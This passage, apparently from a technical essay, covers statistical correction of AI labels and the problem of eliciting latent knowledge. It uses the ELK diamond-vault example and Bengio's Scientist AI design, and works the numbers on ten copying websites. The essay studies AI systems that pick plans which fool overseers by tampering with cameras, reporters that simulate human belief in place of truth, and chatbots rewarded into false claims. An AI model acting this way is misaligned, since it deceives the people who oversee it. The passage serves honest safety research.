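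$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(\tilde X_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

This is essentially AIPW with "checked" in place of "treated". If the researchers choose the checked cases at random, every case has the same known chance of selection, so the propensity error is zero. The estimate is then unbiased even if the predictor is bad.

For example, suppose software examines satellite photographs of 100,000 plots of forest and labels 30% of them as cleared. Researchers visit 400 plots chosen at random. On 8% of these the software reported clearing that had not happened, and on 2% it missed real clearing. Its total is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 27%. Treating the software's labels as true would have given a much narrower but wrong interval of 29.7% to 30.3%.

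The 400 visits alone would also have given a valid interval, but a wider one, about 20% to 28%. Without the software's labels, researchers would need about 750 visits to match the precision of the combined estimate. The gain depends on how accurate the labels are. If they were unrelated to the truth, the combined interval would be wider than the one from visits alone. A later version of the method by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic therefore multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen from the data, which can shrink to zero if the predictions are useless.

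As with targeted maximum likelihood, the correction applies to the average and does not make the labels of unvisited plots any more reliable. It requires that the visitors choose plots at random and can see whether each one has been cleared. If they go only to plots near roads, where clearing is more common, they no longer know each plot's chance of selection and have to model it.

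## AI systems that answer questions about hidden facts

Checking a random sample of forest plots works because a visitor can see whether the trees are gone. People also want AI systems to answer questions that nobody can settle by looking, such as whether a complicated plan is safe or what a historical figure intended. The training data for such questions mostly contain what people have said about them, which may be wrong.

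### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that runs the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some plans may look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

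If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly even in these cases, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting this information **eliciting latent knowledge**, or ELK. The obvious approach is to train a second output, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they would collect the training examples while a weaker AI runs the vault.

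Two different reporters could result. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The **direct translator** looks up the diamond's position and reports which of these places it corresponds to. The **human simulator** uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating the observations correctly and then filling in the hidden part as a human would.

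The two reporters agree on every question whose answer people can check, so they have the same training loss, and more training examples of the same kind can't separate them. They disagree when a plan fools people, and with a human simulator, the system's search for plans that look good would favour those plans.

Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Suppose people wrongly label 100 of 10,000 examples, always in the way the footage would suggest, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. Both fit the other 9,900 labels equally well. But the simulator gives each wrong label a probability of 99% and the translator gives it 1%, so the full set of labels is $99^{100}$, or roughly $10^{200}$, times as likely under the simulator.

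Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they did not need to show that training usually produces the simulator. They thought it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

Later proposals tried to make training select the translator even when both reporters fit the training data. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to proposals based on how easily a reporter's workings can be adapted to other tasks, such as predicting what people will say. A human simulator with deliberately scrambled workings could not be adapted to other tasks, so it could pass. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler and faster than the translator.

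ELK also assumes that the predictor has knowledge to elicit. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the diamond must be a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people, because otherwise there might be no natural difference between translating and simulating.

### The Scientist AI design

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, want to change the training data and the training objective so that the truth of a claim has its own variable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, called Scientist AI, as of July 2026. The paper contains requirements, proofs and informal arguments, but no trained system.

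The first step is to rewrite the training text so that every record is true. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record becomes a **communication act**, which states that the website made the claim on a given date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems are recorded as facts. Whether the Earth is flat is then a latent variable, named by the sentence "The Earth is flat."

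A neural network called the Predictor learns to give $Q(y \mid x)$, the probability that statement $y$ is true given statement $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a broad prior, for example one that favours causal models with short descriptions. The training objective must be zero when $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every question and positive otherwise.

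A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor gives their probabilities. If a record contains somebody's claim that $x$, the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among its proposals. The Predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that the claim is true as well as the probability that somebody would make it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it isn't rewarded for saying what people like to hear, which is one cause of false answers in chatbots.

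Repeating a false claim should not be enough to mislead such a system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the better explanation is that a group of people holds false beliefs, because this also fits everything else we know about the planet.

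The Scientist AI design deals with part of the ELK problem. Its latent variables have names in plain language, so a user can ask about them directly, whereas the predictor's variables in the original problem have no names and nobody knows which ones represent the diamond. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still contain beliefs that it never expresses in words. A name also doesn't determine what a variable tracks, as Steinhardt argued about utility functions. A variable called "the diamond is in the vault" could track whether people would think it is there.

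### What the accuracy argument assumes and guarantees

The argument that the Predictor will be accurate has four main assumptions:

- the model class is realisable, meaning that at least one causal model the prior allows is exactly right;
- the data are informative, so that as records accumulate they reveal as much about the causal model as all the observable variables could;
- factual latents dominate, meaning that the most probable causal models explain what people say largely through facts about the world, and not just through what other people have said;
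- the semantics are adequate, so that the Predictor does not confidently misread a factual sentence, and any ambiguity shows up as uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues support the first assumption by allowing models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which covers every known scientific theory. This is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, though a real network can represent far less. They describe the third and fourth assumptions as premises for experiments to test. In the interview, Bengio also described the idea that reasoning about the truth greatly improves predictions as an assumption about how the world works.

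They also assume that with enough training, $Q$ comes close to $P_n$ on nearly all the questions users ask. So the Predictor will rarely be confident in an answer that is uncertain under the posterior. For example, if $Q$ is within 5 percentage points of $P_n$, it can't be above 95% when $P_n$ is below 90%.

This guarantee covers only how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, not how closely the posterior matches the truth. Assuming informative data doesn't ensure that the posterior is close to the truth, because the assumption only compares the records with everything observable, and two different causal models can make the same predictions about everything observable.

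Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it reflects the posterior and is not chosen for its effects. They acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, so an honest answer can be wrong. Their safety theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) seemed to promise more. He said that the system may not report everything it has learned, but that with enough data and computation we can trust it when it is confident. His argument covers statements that follow from the data. For other questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies in a certain range, say between 0.9 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, but the answer describes the posterior probability, not whether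 the action will cause harm.

### Ten sources that always agree

A small example shows how wrong an honest posterior can be. Ten websites answer the same yes-or-no questions, for which yes and no are equally often correct. The ten always agree, because nine of them copy the first, which is right 70% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the copying assumes ten independent sources, each right with probability $r$. In this model, the probability that all ten say yes to a question is

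$$\tfrac12 r^{10} + \tfrac12 (1-r)^{10},$$

and the probability that all ten say no is the same.

At the first site's true accuracy, $r = 0.7$, the model implies that the ten will agree on only 2.8% of questions. They actually agree on all of them, so maximum likelihood estimation sets $r$ to 1. The model then gives ten yeses and ten noes a probability of one half each. This matches the true distribution of reports exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, so no further reports could provide evidence against the model. But it gives every consensus answer a 100% probability of being correct, when 30% of them are wrong.

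The chain rule splits the KL divergence into a term for the reports, which is zero, and a term for the hidden answers, which is infinite because the model gives zero probability to errors that happen 30% of the time. Setting $r = 0$, so that all ten sites are always wrong, fits the reports equally well, and only a prior belief that sites are right more often than wrong rules it out.

As in the Gaussian example with a hidden common cause, a larger model class doesn't solve the problem, even if it is realisable. If nine sites copy the first, the reports are half yes and half no whatever the first site's accuracy, so any conclusion about that accuracy has to come from the prior.

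If describing the copying and the 70% figure takes 10 more bits than describing ten sites that always tell the truth, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes the wrong model 1,024 times as probable as the true one. Reports can't change these odds, so the posterior probability that each consensus is correct is 99.97%.

A different prior does much better. Suppose copying and independence are equally probable at first, and the accuracy in each case could be anything from 50% to 100%. After 100 unanimous answers, copying is about 500 times as probable as independence, because independent sites agree that often only if they are almost perfectly accurate. The posterior probability that each consensus is correct is about 75%. This is close to the truth only because of the range the analyst chose for the accuracy, and more reports would not improve it.

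Both posteriors are honest as Bengio and colleagues define the term. If nobody ever records the correct answers, a Predictor that matched the first posterior would also be accurate by their definition.

The records of real websites also include publication dates. Sites that always publish after the first one and repeat its typing errors are probably copying it, but this doesn't show how often the first site is right.

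Researchers can distinguish the models by checking some answers. If they check 10 questions chosen at random, there is a 2.8% chance that the consensus is right on all of them, and a single wrong answer rules out the model with perfect sites. With 100 checks, they could estimate the first site's accuracy to within about 9 percentage points. The system could then give each consensus answer about a 70% probability of being right, although it still couldn't identify which ones are wrong.

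### Does varied evidence expose the error?

A latent variable might not represent what it is named for. Bengio and colleagues reply that the variable must help to explain many kinds of record, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, measurements, and claims by different authors at different times. A variable with the wrong meaning may fit some of these records but generally not all, and the model will need a longer description to account for those it doesn't fit.

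We can test this reply on the ten websites, where the fitted variable actually tracks what the first site said. Suppose an instrument also measures the correct answer, is right 80% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the site's. It will agree with the sites on $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of questions. This agreement rate does not expose the error, because a model in which the sites are always right fits just as well if the instrument is right only 62% of the time.

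A second instrument of the same kind does expose it. The two instruments agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions, but they would agree on only 53% if the sites were perfect and each instrument were right 62% of the time. A hundred questions are usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

With three independent kinds of evidence, we can even calculate the sites' accuracy without checking any answers. For a source with accuracy $a$, let $c = 2a - 1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect source. For two sources with independent errors, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their $c$ values. This difference is 0.24 between the sites and either instrument and 0.36 between the instruments, so

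$$c_{\text{sites}}^2 = \frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{0.36} = 0.16.$$

If the sites are right more often than wrong, $c_{\text{sites}} = 0.4$ and their accuracy is 70%.

So the reply works when the errors in different kinds of evidence are unrelated. The shape of the Earth is an easy case, because evidence from satellites, eclipses and time zones is unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

The calculation doesn't work when the sites and instruments share errors. Suppose the sites and both instruments respond to an appearance, such as what a camera shows, that matches the truth only 75% of the time, and their accuracies of 70%, 80% and 80% measure how often they match the appearance. The agreement rates are unchanged, so the calculation still gives 70% for the sites. But the sites are right only $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 60\%$ of the time.

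Testing with paraphrases and translations doesn't help here, since a false claim is still false when reworded or translated. Checking for logical consistency doesn't help much either if the false beliefs are consistent with each other. A variable that tracks what well-informed people believe could pass all these tests, just as the human simulator could.

Many questions also have no relevant measurements. Bengio said in the interview that the only evidence available about what people want, and about psychology, history and society, is usually communication acts. Explaining these acts requires assumptions about when people are mistaken or insincere. The need for such assumptions also makes it hard to infer preferences from behaviour.

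When someone at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of a latent variable would drift. He suggested checking it against the meaning that an ordinary language model gives the same words. This check would catch unusual readings, but not a mistake that both systems share.

The July 2026 paper also proposes inspecting the Explainer's hidden statements, comparing its answers to "is $x$ true?" and "did somebody claim $x$?", and checking that its answers stay consistent under paraphrase, translation and contradiction. The model with perfect websites would pass the consistency tests, because it gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. In a harder test, researchers would keep known answers to some questions out of the training data, leave in the mistaken claims about those questions, and see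 what the system reports.

### Critics and experiments

The blog post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that no amount of data can determine the right causal model without causal assumptions or actions. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this, but Scientist AI doesn't have to take the actions itself. According to Bengio, its training data could include the results of any agent's actions, so it could learn from experiments run by others. The objection therefore applies mainly to questions that nobody has tested with an informative experiment.

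A commenter on the post replied that two causal assumptions are readily available: causes generally precede effects, and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The second assumption can fail in the same way as the model of ten independent websites. For example, many doctors in the 1990s believed that hormone therapy protected the heart, based on cohort studies that shared a flaw.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI will average over them and have no drive to find out which is right. Averaging is a sensible way to represent uncertainty, but it leaves people to decide which experiments to run.

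LawZero had not yet run its main experiments on honesty when Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, shortly before the July paper. He planned to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch. He also planned to fine-tune existing models on the rewritten data and see whether they became more honest without losing ability. The theoretical guarantees require training from scratch, so the fine-tuned models would not have them.

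In Liang and colleagues' experiment with simulated shoppers, rewarding answers that raters could not yet check encouraged false claims. This supports Bengio's decision not to reward answers for pleasing people. The experiment doesn't test whether a latent variable would track the truth without that reward. Larger networks alone may not ensure that it does, since in experiments with known processes the kind of training data usually mattered more than network size.

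### Remedies and what they need

**Checked samples** need to be drawn at random from all the questions of interest, and people need to be able to check the answers. Suppose people can check only a quarter of the questions, and the first website is right on 97% of those and 61% of the rest, or 70% overall. A hundred checks would find about 97 correct answers, so the site would look much more accurate than it is. Prediction-powered inference wouldn't correct this, because the questions people can't check have no chance of being selected.

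ELK is an extreme case of the same difficulty, because the hard questions are the ones people can't check. Some answers become known later, as with forecasts. For other questions, researchers could investigate a few chosen at random, though this would be slow and expensive. Where neither is possible, no random sample of checked questions will represent the hard ones.

We can still calculate **bounds** on the site's accuracy in that case. In the example, 25% of the site's answers are to checkable questions, and 97% of those are right. If we know nothing about the rest, the site's overall accuracy is between 24% and 99%. The range narrows to between 62% and 97% if we can defend the assumption that the site does at least as well as a coin flip on the uncheckable questions, and no better than on the checkable ones.

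**Interventions** require access to the process that produces the evidence. To find out whether other websites copy the first one, researchers could ask the first site to withhold its answers to a few randomly chosen questions. Sites that only copy would then leave those questions unanswered, unlike independent sites. This would reveal copying, but not how often the first site is right.

In the vault, people could secretly replace the diamond with a convincing fake and record the swap. The footage would then show what looks like the diamond still in place, so the direct translator would give a different answer from a simulator of somebody who sees only the footage. But training on these examples might instead produce a simulator of somebody who also knows about the swaps. That simulator would still be wrong about kinds of tampering that people can't stage or don't understand.

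Bengio points out that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal. Suppose the websites are equally likely to be right all the time or right 70% of the time. Checking one random answer would then provide 0.17 bits of information on average, and settling the question takes 1 bit. Asking an eleventh site that also copies would provide none. But if a system gives no probability to the 70% hypothesis, it will calculate that checking an answer would provide no information either. People therefore need to choose some checks without relying on the system's estimate of how much they would reveal.

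**Abstention** requires a measure of uncertainty that includes the possibility that the model is wrong. The Scientist AI can decline to answer, and Bengio and colleagues recommend that it do so when uncertainty is large. But the safety margins in their accuracy argument allow for errors in approximating the posterior, not for errors in the posterior itself. With the model of ten perfect websites, the system would detect no uncertainty, so it would answer every question and get 30% of them wrong.

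A safer rule would be to answer only if every model that fits the records about equally well gives the answer a probability of at least 95%. The copying model, with its unknown accuracy, would then be enough to stop the system from endorsing the consensus. But the system might hardly ever answer, because for almost any causal question, some model fits the observations perfectly and gives a different answer. Somebody therefore has to use knowledge from outside the data to decide which models are too implausible to consider.
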